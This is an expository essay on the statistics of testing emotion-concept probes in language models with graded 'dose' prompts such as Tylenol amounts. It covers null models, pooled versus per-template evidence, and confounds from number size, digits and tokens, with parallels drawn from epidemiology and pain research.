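$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{null scores}\ge\text{observed score}\}}{B+1}$$

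The smallest value this can give is 1/(*B* + 1), or about 0.048 with 20 null versions and 0.0099 with 100.

The size of the rise is a more useful score than the Spearman correlation. If the activations lie close to a line, about half of all random directions have a Spearman correlation of 1, so no probe can get a p-value much below 0.5 with that score, however well it tracks fear. A random direction picks up only about 1.5 percent of the movement in Gemma's activation space, so a probe that picked up 20 percent would stand out even if both curves were perfectly monotone.

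A vector can stand out from random directions fairly easily, because activations vary much more along some directions than others and a vector built from real text is likely to lean towards the high-variance ones. One could make a stricter null by shuffling the emotion labels on the stories and building new "emotion" vectors from the shuffled sets. In the paper's own example, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

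### Nineteen of 24

The counts from Hong's reproduction on Llama 3.1 8B can be compared with these nulls. Like the original, the reproduction took readouts for "afraid", "happy", "sad" and "calm" on six templates, which makes 24 series. Spearman's correlation had the expected sign in 19 series (the pass mark was 17) and an absolute value above 0.7 in 20 (the pass mark was 12).

Five series did not have the expected sign, but only four fell short of 0.7 in absolute value. So at least one of the five, and possibly all five, trended strongly in the wrong direction. The second criterion counts such a trend as a success because it uses absolute values.

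If every order were equally likely and each template had five numbers, about three of the 24 series would exceed 0.7 in absolute value by chance, far fewer than the 20 that did. But if the activations moved along straight lines, all 24 would exceed 0.7, whatever the vectors represented. The count of strong trends is therefore good evidence that Llama's activations change in an orderly way with the number, but very little evidence about emotion.

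The signs are more informative. The probability of getting at least 19 heads in 24 fair coin tosses is about 0.3 percent. But the 24 series are not independent. "Calm" tends to fall when "afraid" rises, and a single shift from pleasant towards unpleasant could produce all four expected signs for a template. Hollowell found such an axis in Gemma. It runs from "optimistic" and "cheerful" to "terrified" and "hysterical", and accounts for 26.7 percent of the variance among the 171 emotion vectors.

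If the four signs in each template always matched, the 24 signs would amount to only six independent coin flips. Nineteen of 24 signs is close to five of six templates, which has the 11 percent probability worked out above. The signs can't match in every template, since 19 is not a multiple of four, so the strength of the evidence lies somewhere between that of six flips and that of 24, probably nearer to six. Even six may be too many if a larger number pushes the activation the same way in every template, because the templates would then not be independent.

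### Pooled trends and individual series

A significant trend across many series can coexist with frequent reversals within them. Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, trained 45 small language models on speech addressed to children. Three model sizes and three lengths of training made nine cells, each with five models that differed only in their random seed. The dose was the number of times a text labelled an object ("that is a ball"), from zero to three. The outcome was how much more probable the model made the labelled noun than another noun at the end of the text, rather than a probe's readout. Each cell had 25 series, one for each combination of its five models and five pairs of nouns.

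The pooled trend was positive in all nine cells, with every *p*-value below 0.002. But in the cell with the largest models and the longest training, only 12 of the 25 series rose at every step. Random ordering would produce about one such series, so 12 is well above chance, but the pooled result for that cell (Kendall 0.317, *p* about 0.00003) does not show that most series reversed somewhere. Cacioli had preregistered a requirement that more than half the series in every cell be strictly monotone, and this cell failed it.

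The average slope did not show how consistently the series rose either. The smallest models with the shortest training had the shallowest slope of all nine cells, 0.576, yet all 25 of their series rose at every step. The cell where only 12 of 25 series did so had a slope of 1.067. Kendall's correlation for the smallest models was only 0.391 when pooled, although it must have been 1 within each series. Pooling compares one noun pair at a low dose with another at a higher dose, and differences between the pairs lower the correlation.

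In the models trained longest, the reversals were concentrated at the second and third repetitions, a pattern visible in plots of the individual series but hidden in the pooled trend. Cacioli suggests that these models had learned that parents eventually change the subject, so that a third mention makes a fourth less likely.

### Why templates are the unit of replication

The 25 series in each of Cacioli's cells also overlap in content, since they use only five pairs of nouns. The same problem arises in a dose test when a researcher treats each prompt as an independent observation. Running the Tylenol template at 100 doses might give a smooth curve and a very small *p*-value. But if the activations move along a line, the sign of **u** · **v** for that sentence determines the direction of the trend across all 100 points. More doses help to show the shape of the curve, but they don't show that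 the trend would hold in a different sentence.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) shows how misleading prompt-level statistics can be. It built a direction for whether a gambler's earlier gains or losses had been realised or existed only on paper, and tested whether the projection onto it predicted how much a model would bet. Across individual prompts, a one-standard-deviation increase in projection was associated with an 84 Swiss franc increase in the wager (*p* < 0.00001). After controls for features such as the source of the prompt, the size of the amounts and whether the outcome was a gain or a loss, the difference shrank to 5 francs (*p* = 0.776). Within matched pairs of prompts, the correlation between the change in projection and the change in wager was only 0.072. Prompts of the same type had similar projections and similar wagers, so treating them as independent made the two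 appear linked.

For a dose test, the simplest remedy is to reduce each template to one result, such as whether the readout rises overall, and count templates. Under the coin-flip null, the probability that the readout rises in six out of six templates is 1/64. The probability is about 1 percent for at least nine out of ten and about 5 percent for at least eight out of ten. These figures assume that the templates differ in more than minor details. Ten versions of "I just took X mg of" with ten drug names would be close to a single template.

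### Choosing layers, positions and vectors

A researcher who looks at many curves before choosing one to report is much more likely to find a trend in the predicted direction. Ten readout positions, 46 layers and 171 emotion vectors give 78,660 curves for a single template. Even under random ordering, more than 650 of them would follow a given order of five doses perfectly, and about half would under the straight-line null.

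The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people, because the analysis tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. The paper deliberately produces a similar artefact. It runs 300 film-review sentences through a BERT with random weights and correlates each main direction of variation at each layer with the sentences' sentiment. Some of these correlations pass the usual 5 percent significance threshold, though the network has learned nothing. A standard correction for multiple tests should remove them.

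Corrections of that kind are harder to apply to emotion vectors because the vectors overlap heavily. In Hollowell's replication, "afraid" has a cosine similarity of 0.987 with "scared" and 0.983 with "frightened". In *Gemotions*, a replication on the newer Gemma 4 31B, five dimensions explain about 70 percent of the variance among all 171 vectors at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. If "afraid", "scared" and "frightened" all rise with the dose, that is one finding reported three times. Because there are far fewer than 171 independent chances of a false success, a correction that treats the vectors as independent would be too strict.

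Layers overlap in the same way. In Hollowell's measurements, the pattern of similarities among the emotion vectors was almost identical from layer 27 to layer 34, with a similarity score of 0.999 against layer 31, so a trend that appears at all eight layers has not passed eight independent tests. Over a wider range, the sign of a trend can depend on the layer. *Don't Ask* (2026) built probes from pairs of opposite system prompts and found that extreme variance in a single coordinate distorted the results. Without rescaling each coordinate by its variance, the separation between the two poles collapsed or reversed over whole ranges of layers.

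Fixing the layer, the position and the vectors before looking at the curves avoids most of this. The emotion studies did this well for layers, with Hollowell and Hong both following the Anthropic team's rule of reading about two-thirds of the way through the model. If a search is unavoidable, repeating the whole search for every null version and comparing the best results makes the test fair.

Selection can also happen before the main experiment. Hong chose Llama 3.1 8B because it passed the most checks in a smaller trial of several open models, and those checks included an earlier version of the numerical test. Its success is therefore a poor estimate of how often other models would pass. Two other checks, unrelated to the numerical test, failed at first and passed after Hong fixed mistakes in the code. Both fixes look legitimate, but researchers are more likely to look for bugs when a check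 fails than when it passes. The numerical test passed, and the impossible "cosine similarities" it produced stayed in the report.

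## Why a rising curve is weak evidence but still informative

Suppose a dose test avoids these statistical problems. The researchers fixed the layer and the vector in advance, and the "afraid" readout rises in every template. Whether the probe has found a graded concept still depends on what else could have made the readout rise.

### The argument, premise by premise

The inference from a rising curve to a graded concept has three premises:

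1. The degree of the concept rises along the series.
2. Nothing else that changes along the series moves the readout.
3. The probe reads this concept and not a related one.

If all three hold, only the concept can have caused the rise, so the activations must encode its degree, at least in order.

The first premise fails if the model cannot distinguish dangerous doses from safe ones, or if the prompt does not lead it to do so. Most confounds undermine the second premise. The size of the number can move the readout if the probe overlaps with a direction the model uses for quantities in general, and extra digits or tokens can move it if it depends on how the number is written. A longer prompt moves the colon to a later position, which matters if the readout drifts with position. An activation with a larger norm raises the projection even if it does not turn towards the vector. In a series that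 uses words such as "mild" and "severe" instead of numbers, the emotional associations of those words can move the readout by themselves. Related concepts such as danger or urgency threaten the third premise, because they rise along with fear and the vector may represent one of them instead.

The third premise needs support from outside the dose test, since the test is itself supposed to help establish what the probe reads. Sofroniew and colleagues provide some support by checking which output tokens each vector makes more likely. The top five for "afraid" included "panic" and "terror", which ties the vector to fear. But the fragment "trem", presumably from "tremble", was in the top five for both "afraid" and "nervous", and they write that their vectors probably still carry some confounds from the stories. Even a correctly named vector can respond to something other than the user's situation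 when it is read at the colon. The "loving" readout rose for all twelve of their test messages, including one about a break-in, which they consider consistent with Claude's tendency to answer with empathy.

### How much a pass is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the readout depends on the degree of the concept, and *T* a monotone trend in the predicted direction. Then

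$$\frac{P(H\mid T)}{P(\text{not }H\mid T)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(T\mid H)}{P(T\mid \text{not }H)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a monotone trend has probability 0.9 if *H* is true and 0.5 if it is false. The 0.5 is the probability for a random direction if the activations move along a straight line. The likelihood ratio is 1.8. Starting from even odds, a pass raises the probability of *H* to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64, and a failure lowers it to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17. With these numbers, a failure is more informative than a pass because it divides the odds by five, while a pass multiplies them by only 1.8.

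The 0.5 is an average over the different ways *H* could be false. Suppose there are two, equally likely. In one, the probe detects only vocabulary, which is the same in every prompt, so it never shows a trend. In the other, it follows the size of the number and always shows one. A pass then rules out the vocabulary detector, so the remaining 0.36 probability that *H* is false is the probability that the probe follows number size.

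Testing more templates would not remove that doubt, because a probe that follows number size passes them all. A probe that follows the concept has a one in ten chance of failing each one. If those failures are independent, six passes leave the probability of *H* at 0.52, barely above where it started. Treating the six passes as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, would wrongly raise it to 0.97.

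A control series does better because it tests the remaining alternative, that the probe follows number size. The researcher puts the same numbers into a harmless sentence, and the probe passes only if its readout rises in the dangerous series and not in the harmless one. If a probe that follows number size passes this combined test one time in five, the overall chance of a false pass drops from 0.5 to 0.1.

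| Test (illustrative) | Chance of a pass if *H* is true | Chance of a pass if *H* is false | *H* after a pass | *H* after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose test alone | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| With a control series | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| With a control that a good probe sometimes fails | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Dose test alone, code may be curved | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

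The third row allows for a probe that follows the concept but fails the control because it also responds somewhat to the number. Even then, a pass with the control is much stronger evidence for *H* than a pass without one. In the last row, the model may encode the concept along a curve, so that the readout depends on the degree but reverses somewhere. Neither a pass nor a failure is then much evidence about *H*.

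### The same dispute in epidemiology

In *The Environment and Disease*, Austin Bradford Hill (1965) listed nine things to consider before concluding that an association between an exposure and a disease is causal. The fifth was a "biological gradient", or dose-response curve. The death rate from lung cancer rises with the number of cigarettes smoked per day, and Hill thought this added a great deal to the simpler finding that smokers die of it more often than non-smokers. If light smokers had died of it more often than heavy smokers, he wrote, the case would have been weaker but not necessarily destroyed. He did not treat any of the nine as indisputable evidence or as a requirement.

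The standard objection is that a confounder can have a gradient of its own. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, give a simplified example involving alcohol and tuberculosis. Overcrowded housing might lead people to drink more and also expose them to infection. If overcrowding increases with drinking, so will tuberculosis, even if alcohol has no effect on it. They conclude that a gradient may add less to a causal case than people commonly assume. GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, nevertheless lets reviewers raise their certainty in non-randomised studies by one level when they find a gradient.

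How much a gradient helps depends on how closely the confounder would have to follow the dose. Among the British doctors whose figures Hill quotes, the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 in non-smokers. It was about 8, 20 and 32 times as high in the three groups of smokers, from lightest to heaviest. Suppose smoking were harmless and a hidden factor multiplied the death rate by *K*. If a share *q*₀ of non-smokers and a share *q*₁ of a smoking group had the factor, the ratio of their death rates would be

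$$\frac{1+(K-1)q_1}{1+(K-1)q_0}\le\frac{q_1}{q_0}$$

The factor would have to be at least 32 times as common among the heaviest smokers as among non-smokers, however deadly it was. If 2 percent of non-smokers had it, so would at least 16, 40 and 64 percent of the three smoking groups, from lightest to heaviest. Hill argued that anything "so intimately linked" with smoking and the amount smoked should be easy to detect, and nobody had detected such a factor.

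The statistician Paul Rosenbaum asked in 2003 whether a dose-response relationship makes a study less sensitive to hidden bias, meaning that only a larger bias could explain away the result. He concluded that this depends on the data. In *Design sensitivity in observational studies* (2004), he proposed a way to quantify how much strategies of this kind help to distinguish real effects from hidden biases.

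Hill could reject the vague objection that some unknown feature might explain the smoking data. But in a Tylenol series, a critic can point to a specific feature that might explain the rising readout, which is the size of the number in the prompt.

A dose test has one advantage over the smoking studies because it is an experiment. Changing the number certainly caused the change in the readout, but it is still unclear which property of the number was responsible. Another of Hill's examples, the nickel refiners of South Wales, has the same structure. From 1929 to 1938, sixteen of about a thousand workers and pensioners died of lung cancer, compared with one expected from national rates. Eleven died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with an expected fraction of one. All the excess deaths were among workers in the chemical processes. Hill considered the hazard proven, although no one had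 identified the substance that caused it. A health inspector can act on that finding without knowing the substance. But calling a vector "afraid" is a claim about which property of the number changed the readout, and the dose curve does not identify that property.

Repeating a flawed comparison doesn't help either. Hill describes a study that compared ulcer patients with hernia patients by asking about recent crises at home. Someone whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he can put off a hernia operation. Recent crises will therefore be more common among the ulcer patients every time someone repeats the study, whether or not crises cause ulcers.

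Shimonovich and colleagues suggest looking for an outcome that the exposure cannot affect but the confounder can. In their example of drinking and tuberculosis, that outcome is head lice, which overcrowding helps spread but drinking does not cause. If lice are still associated with drinking after adjusting for overcrowding, the adjustment was probably incomplete, and the link between drinking and tuberculosis is suspect too. A control series applies the same idea to a probe.

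### Pain or salience

Pain researchers have faced the same problem with a brain response instead of a probe. A brief laser pulse on the hand causes a pricking pain and, within about 400 milliseconds, a series of waves in the EEG, the electrical activity recorded at the scalp. Stronger pulses hurt more and produce larger waves. In the 96 participants of *Alpha and gamma oscillation amplitudes synergistically predict the perception*, the average pain ratings at four increasing laser energies were 3.8, 4.9, 6.6 and 7.7, and the two largest waves, N2 and P2, grew as well. Because of such curves, some researchers took the waves as a direct measure of how the brain codes pain intensity, and some called them "pain-evoked potentials".

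In *Determinants of Laser-Evoked EEG Responses*, Iannetti, Hughes and colleagues (2008) changed the waves while the pain stayed the same. They gave seven volunteers sets of three identical pulses, one second apart, at one of four energies. A few seconds after each set, the volunteers rated the pain of each pulse from 0 to 100. The ratings rose with the energy but did not change significantly from the first pulse to the third. The waves shrank sharply from the first pulse to the second (by 32 percent for an early wave called N1, 55 percent for N2 and 39 percent for P2), but did not shrink significantly further at the third.

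The relationship between the waves and the pain also weakened. For the first pulse, differences in pain accounted for 56 to 70 percent of the variance in wave size. For the second and third pulses, the waves grew less steeply with pain. Someone who had calibrated N2 as a measure of pain using the first pulses would have badly underestimated the pain of the second.

The volunteers might have given three similar ratings out of habit, since the pulses in a set were always equally strong. To test this, Iannetti and colleagues varied the energy within each set for five people, and the ratings followed the energy of each pulse.

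They concluded that the waves depend mainly on salience, meaning a stimulus's ability to capture attention. A stronger pulse is both more painful and more salient, so the original dose curves could not separate the two. Repetition makes a pulse more expected, and so less salient, without making it hurt less. The first of the three premises held because pain rose with the energy, but the second failed because salience also rose and changed the waves. The size of the waves is therefore not a direct measure of pain, though the brain activity behind them may still play a part in it.

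Seven volunteers is a small sample, and repeating a pulse makes it less novel as well as less salient. Later work supports salience over novelty. *Habituation of phase-locked local field potentials and gamma-band oscillations* describes an experiment in which Ronga and collaborators changed the strength of the third pulse. The response recovered when the pulse became stronger but not when it became weaker, although either change makes the pulse novel. In *Nociceptive laser-evoked brain potentials do not reflect nociceptive-specific neural activity*, Mouraux and Iannetti (2009) found that the part of the response common to different senses followed people's ratings of salience, whichever sense the researchers stimulated.

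Controls can also support the original interpretation. In *The parietal operculum preferentially encodes heat pain and not salience*, Horing, Sprenger and Büchel (2019) scanned volunteers' brains while alternating heat with sound, each at six intensities. Three of the heat intensities were painful, and three of the sounds were unpleasant. The team analysed 26 people whose skin conductance, a sign of bodily arousal, responded equally to heat and sound. Activity in the parietal operculum preferentially followed pain. A curve for heat alone could not have distinguished this region from one that responds to anything salient.

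### What the test was for

Dose tests take little compute. Six templates with five doses each make thirty prompts, and each prompt needs only one forward pass, with no reply to generate. The test is worth running even if passing it is only modest evidence, because a failure can reveal a bad monitor early.

The prediction that "afraid" would rise and "calm" would fall was also specific enough to fail. The words in the template stay the same throughout a series, so a probe that responded only to them would have given flat curves for both. The test therefore answers the concern about vocabulary well. Anthropic first checked the vectors on a large collection of documents, and presents this test as a way to gain further confidence that they pick up more than surface cues.

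But the rising curves cannot support the other part of Sofroniew and colleagues' conclusion, that the vectors do not merely track numerical patterns. Only the number changes along each curve. Even in their comparison of 1000 with 8000 mg, the more dangerous dose is also the larger number.

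## When the dose is a number: number size, digits and tokens

Number size, digit count and token count can all rise with the dose in a Tylenol series, and any of them could change the "afraid" readout. Larger numbers are also less common in the model's training text, so frequency could affect the readout too.

### One token or two

Llama 3 has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, as Levy and Geva note in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024). *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) reports the same for Llama 3.1. Larger whole numbers take more than one token. Of the 26 test numbers in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026), 25 were single tokens in Llama 3, and only 1000 was above 999.

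The splitting rule in Llama 3's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, takes up to three digits at a time from the left. The doses should therefore split like this:

| Dose (mg) | Digits | Tokens | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 | 1 | 500 |
| 1000 | 4 | 2 | 100, 0 |
| 2000 | 4 | 2 | 200, 0 |
| 4000 | 4 | 2 | 400, 0 |
| 8000 | 4 | 2 | 800, 0 |
| 16000 | 5 | 2 | 160, 00 |

Hong's series on Llama 3.1 starts with 500 mg and 1000 mg, so its first step adds a token. This moves every later token one position further from the start, including the last one, where Hong took the readout. The change in position can have an effect of its own.

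In a series of 500, 1000, 2000, 4000 and 8000 mg, a readout that depended only on the number of tokens would be low at 500 mg and the same at the other four doses. With tied ranks averaged, its Spearman correlation with the dose would be 0.71, just above Hong's threshold of 0.7 for a strong trend. Real readouts rarely tie exactly. If tiny random differences ordered the four higher doses, the correlation would still be above 0.7 in 5 of the 24 possible orders, or 21 percent, compared with 7 percent when the order of all five doses is random.

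Starting the series at 1000 avoids this in Llama but not in every model. Mistral 7B uses one token per digit, so the numbers would gain another token at 10,000.

### Models arrange numbers by size

Under Weber's law, the smallest difference people can notice between two stimuli is proportional to the size of the stimuli. One extra candle is easier to notice among ten than among a hundred. A logarithmic scale, on which equal ratios take up equal distances, would produce this pattern. Cacioli tested whether language models arrange numbers on such a scale.

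The 26 values were the numbers from 1 to 10, then 15, the tens from 20 to 90, and 100, 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1000. Each appeared in five carrier sentences, such as "The number 500 is a quantity". Cacioli recorded the activation at the number, averaged it over the five sentences, and measured the distance between the averages for all 325 pairs of numbers. Two formulas competed to predict the distance between numbers *m* and *n*:

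$$d=a+b\,|m-n| \qquad\text{or}\qquad d=a+b\,|\log m-\log n|$$

The logarithmic formula fitted better than the linear one in all 16 layers of the upper half of both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In Llama's best layers, its R² was 0.83 to 0.88, compared with 0.14 to 0.32 for the linear formula. The logarithmic formula also fitted better in a third model, Qwen 2.5 7B, though less closely than in the other two.

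Longer numbers are also larger, so digit count might have produced some of this pattern. Cacioli attributed 55 to 63 percent of the variance in the distances to log size and 8 to 15 percent to digit count. If the same proportions hold for doses, a comparison such as 1000 mg with 8000 mg, which keeps digit count fixed, removes only the smaller confound.

A logarithmic arrangement also predicts the shape of a dose curve. The doses 500, 1000, 2000, 4000 and 8000 mg are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so a probe that picked up only number size could rise in nearly equal steps, which a reader might easily mistake for a finely graded response to danger. If the doses instead went from 1000 to 9000 mg in equal steps, the same probe's curve would flatten, completing 63 percent of its rise by 4000 mg (log 4 / log 9 = 0.63). A probe that tracked danger should do most of its rising above 4000 mg,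 the usual daily maximum for an adult. This comparison is rough, because nobody knows how steeply a "fear" readout should rise with the dose.

Cacioli read the activations at the number itself, in sentences where nothing depended on its size. The emotion studies read them at the end of the prompt, and information about number size might not reach that position. Cacioli had also planned to read them at the end of the sentence, but did not. Marjieh and colleagues did find information about number size at the end of a prompt. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate how similar two numbers were and read the activations at the final colon, just before the answer. A linear function fitted to those activations predicted the logarithmic distance between the numbers with a correlation of 0.92. However, the task required the model to compare the numbers, so the result doesn't show that this information reaches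 the colon when the task doesn't depend on number size.

Cacioli also tested whether the models use the logarithmic arrangement, by steering them along a direction fitted to log size while they chose the larger of two quantities, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". In layer 5 of Llama, where the arrangement was relatively weak, steering changed the probability of the answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as steering along random directions. In layer 23, where the arrangement was strongest, that ratio was only 1.2. The ratios in Mistral differed less, at 2.9 in layer 13 and 2.3 in layer 22.

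These runs were exploratory. In the preregistered version, the models compared plain digits almost perfectly, so steering had little room to change their answers. The choice of direction is also uncertain, because with 26 numbers and 4,096 dimensions, many directions fit log size perfectly, and another might have had more effect at layer 23.

Hong read Llama 3.1 8B at layer 21, as did Scherbakov and colleagues. That is close to where Cacioli found numbers most clearly arranged by size in Llama 3. An emotion probe at that depth could pick up number size even if the model used it only in earlier layers.

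### Digits and look-alike numbers

To repeat "8000 mg" correctly, a model needs a more exact code than log size. Levy and Geva found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B also encode a number digit by digit. Their probes placed the digits 0 to 9 in order around a circle, like the days of the week in Engels and colleagues' study. Averaged over all but the first few layers, these probes recovered every digit of an unseen number 91 percent of the time in Llama and 92 percent in Mistral. Probes that placed the whole number on one large circle recovered it less than 1 percent of the time. Levy and Geva then moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle in layer 3 of Llama, which should change the digit by 5. Llama output exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 percent of cases and a number close to it in about half.

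A digit circle cannot by itself produce a steady rise from 1000 to 9000 mg. As the leading digit goes from 1 to 9, its point moves 288 degrees around the circle, and any projection of a point that goes more than halfway round must reverse somewhere. For 1000, 2000, 4000 and 8000 mg, the projection rises at every step for only 5 percent of the directions in the plane of the circle, close to the 1 in 24 expected from random ordering. Over a long series, digit codes are therefore more likely to make a curve bumpy than to create a trend. A trend is more likely over a short series such as 1000, 2000, 3000 and 4000 mg, where the projection rises at every step for 30 percent of directions.

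Models also treat numbers as similar when their digits look alike. Marjieh and colleagues asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with a logarithmic distance and with the edit distance, which is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one number into the other. On average, the logarithmic distance alone explained about 61 percent of the variance in the ratings, the edit distance alone 21 percent, and both together 73 percent. When the prompt labelled the numbers as integers, the edit distance alone still explained 16 percent.

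This can affect decisions about quantities. In another experiment, the models had to choose which of two test tubes, at 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to a 785 parts per million target for a compound. The closer one is 791, but 685 shares more digits with the target. Over thousands of such choices, Llama 3.1 8B picked the look-alike 37 percent of the time with three-digit numbers and 47 percent with five-digit ones. GPT-4o did so in fewer than 1 percent of cases. Llama 3.1 8B, the small open model that Hong used for the Tylenol test, thus often confuses how a number looks with how large it is.

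In the Tylenol series, though, look-alike effects would not create a smooth rise. The numbers 1000, 2000, 4000 and 8000 are all one edit apart, so edit distance cannot order them. It can separate 500 from them, because 500 is two edits from each. Written without a comma, 16000 is one edit from 1000 and two from 8000, so look-alike effects would shift the readout for the highest dose back towards that of one of the lowest.

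### Rare numbers and round numbers

Cacioli counted about six million mentions of whole numbers from 1 to 1000 in half a million web documents. Frequency fell with size roughly as

$$f(n)\propto n^{-0.77}$$

so a number ten times as large was about one sixth as common. If a readout rises when the text is unusual, it will tend to rise along a dose series for that reason alone. Round numbers interrupt the decline, since people write 4000 far more often than 3990.

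Cacioli tested whether frequency could explain the logarithmic arrangement by matching the 26 numbers with 26 nouns to which the model gives similar probabilities. The nouns did not form a scale, though they should have if frequency alone arranged words along one. The distances between the nouns correlated only weakly with differences in frequency (0.04 to 0.17), but more strongly with differences in meaning (0.41 to 0.66).

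This makes frequency an unlikely cause of the arrangement by size. Frequency is harder to rule out for an emotion probe, because an unusual dose may be surprising in a way that an unusual noun is not. A direct test would add doses just below and above a round number, such as 3990 and 4010 mg around 4000 mg. Size and danger barely change across these three doses, but frequency changes a great deal, so a jump in the readout at 4000 must be a response to that particular number. Comparing neighbouring doses would also reveal numbers with associations of their own, such as 911, which might raise a fear readout because Americans dial it in an emergency.

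### The step-count control

Scherbakov and colleagues ran the most direct published control for rising numbers. They used four graded series on Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B:

| Series | Range | Values | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol | 1,000–9,000 mg | 9, evenly spaced | 4 |
| Cough syrup | 100–900 ml | 9, evenly spaced | 3 |
| Ibuprofen | 100–19,200 mg | 14, unevenly spaced | 3 to 5 |
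| Steps walked | 1,000–9,000 | 9, evenly spaced | 4 |

In the Tylenol, cough syrup and step-count prompts, a cheerful user reports the amount, says all the pain is gone, and asks for help getting or doing more. The ibuprofen prompt only states the dose and mentions back pain. The researchers computed the cosine similarity at the last token of the prompt for each of their 1,036 concept vectors.

They then gave each vector a score. Writing Δ for the change in cosine between the lowest and highest amount in a series, the score is

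$$S=\frac{\Delta_{\text{Tylenol}}+\Delta_{\text{syrup}}+\Delta_{\text{ibuprofen}}}{3}-\Delta_{\text{steps}}$$

For each model, they plotted the two vectors with the highest scores and one random direction. The selected vectors rose with the drug amounts in all three models. In the step-count series, both the selected vectors and the random directions stayed near zero.

The Tylenol and step-count series use the same nine numbers, so the digits, tokens and frequencies are also the same. If any of these had raised a selected vector's readout by the same amount in both sentences, the step-count curve would have risen too. A larger number is therefore not enough to raise the readout for these vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues' curves could not show this.

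The subtraction works only if the number has the same effect in both sentences. But its effect may depend on how much the number matters to the answer. A model needs the dose to judge whether more Tylenol is safe, but it can encourage someone to walk more without using the step count much. It might therefore carry the size of the dose forward to the end of the prompt, but little information about the number of steps. If number size raised the readout by 0.04 in the Tylenol series and by 0.004 in the step-count series (invented figures), the subtraction would leave 0.036, all of which would look like an effect of danger. A better control would make the number equally relevant but harmless, for example by replacing Tylenol with a substance that is safe at every dose in the series.

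The ranges also differ. The largest ibuprofen dose is 192 times the smallest, while the other three series each span a factor of 9. A probe that followed only log number size would therefore rise more for ibuprofen than for step count, and it would get a positive score equal to 46 percent of its rise in the step-count series. The difference in ranges probably did not decide the result, because such a probe would also have risen clearly with the step count, and the selected vectors did not.

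The score uses only the endpoints of each series, so a vector could score well even if its readout dropped partway through. Plotting the full curves would show such a drop. The intermediate values were also not used to choose the vectors, so a rise across them is better evidence than the distance between the endpoints. It is still not fully independent evidence, because a readout that moves gradually from a low start to a high end has to pass through the middle.

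Choosing the two best vectors out of 1,036 is a bigger problem. If scores varied only by chance and followed a bell curve, the best of 1,036 independent vectors would score about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the second best about 2.9. The plotted random direction was a single draw, so it got no such boost from selection. The selection also favours vectors that stay flat or fall in the step-count series, so those curves are flat partly because of how the researchers chose the vectors.

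The test shows that some vectors in a large collection respond to drug doses and not to step counts, but it doesn't show that a vector chosen in advance would. Testing the vector in the collection that contrasts calm with fear would have been closer to the original Tylenol test.

### When a larger number is better news

A flat step-count curve can also hide an effect of number size. Walking 9,000 steps is a greater achievement than walking 1,000, and that might lower a fear readout by as much as the larger number raises it.

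Templates in which danger falls as the number rises can distinguish a probe that follows danger from one that follows number size. For example, a user might write that a wildfire is {X} metres from the house and ask what to do, with X going from 500 to 8000. The numbers are the same as in the Tylenol series, but 8000 is now the safest value. As X rises, the readout should fall if the probe follows danger and still rise if it follows number size.

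If the probe responds to both, the two series allow a rough estimate of each effect. Let *N* be the change due to the number and *C* the change due to danger, and suppose both have the same size in the two series. Then the readout changes by *N* + *C* in the Tylenol series and by *N* − *C* in the wildfire series, so

$$N=\frac{\Delta_{\text{Tylenol}}+\Delta_{\text{fire}}}{2},\qquad C=\frac{\Delta_{\text{Tylenol}}-\Delta_{\text{fire}}}{2}$$

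If the readout rises by 0.05 for Tylenol and by 0.01 for the wildfire, *N* is 0.03 and *C* is 0.02. The probe then responds to danger, but more strongly to number size, so it would be a poor monitor. If the wildfire readout instead falls by 0.03, *N* is 0.01 and *C* is 0.04.

The assumption of equal sizes is unlikely to hold exactly, because a fire 8 km away is still alarming. Using several templates of each kind helps. With three templates in which a larger number is worse and three in which it is better, a probe that follows only number size moves in the predicted direction in exactly three of the six.

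Changing the unit can reverse the order of the numbers while the rest of the story stays the same. A dose of 8 g is sixteen times as large as one of 500 mg, but 8 is the smaller number. A probe that tracks danger should read higher for 8 g. This control is harder for the model because it has to convert the units. Cacioli tested durations and distances in mixed units and found that activations were less similar for the same quantity in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", than for different quantities in the same unit. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B were also no better than chance at identifying the larger of two quantities in different units. A failure on the 8 g prompt could therefore mean that the model did not convert the dose, so the researcher should also ask it directly which dose is more dangerous.

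### Numbers written as words

Writing "eight thousand milligrams" instead of "8000 mg" removes the digits from the prompt. It also reduces or removes the token problem at the start of the series. The English names for 500, 1000, 2000, 4000, 8000 and 16,000 are all two words long, from "five hundred" to "sixteen thousand". If each word is one token, every prompt in the series has the same number of tokens.

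This control cannot remove number size, since the words still name the same quantities. It may not fully remove digit codes either. Levy and Geva trained digit probes only on numerals, then applied them to the words from "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B. Accuracy varied by layer and peaked at 68.6 percent, or 35 of the 51 numbers. In its middle layers, the model apparently represented many of the words in much the same code as the numerals.

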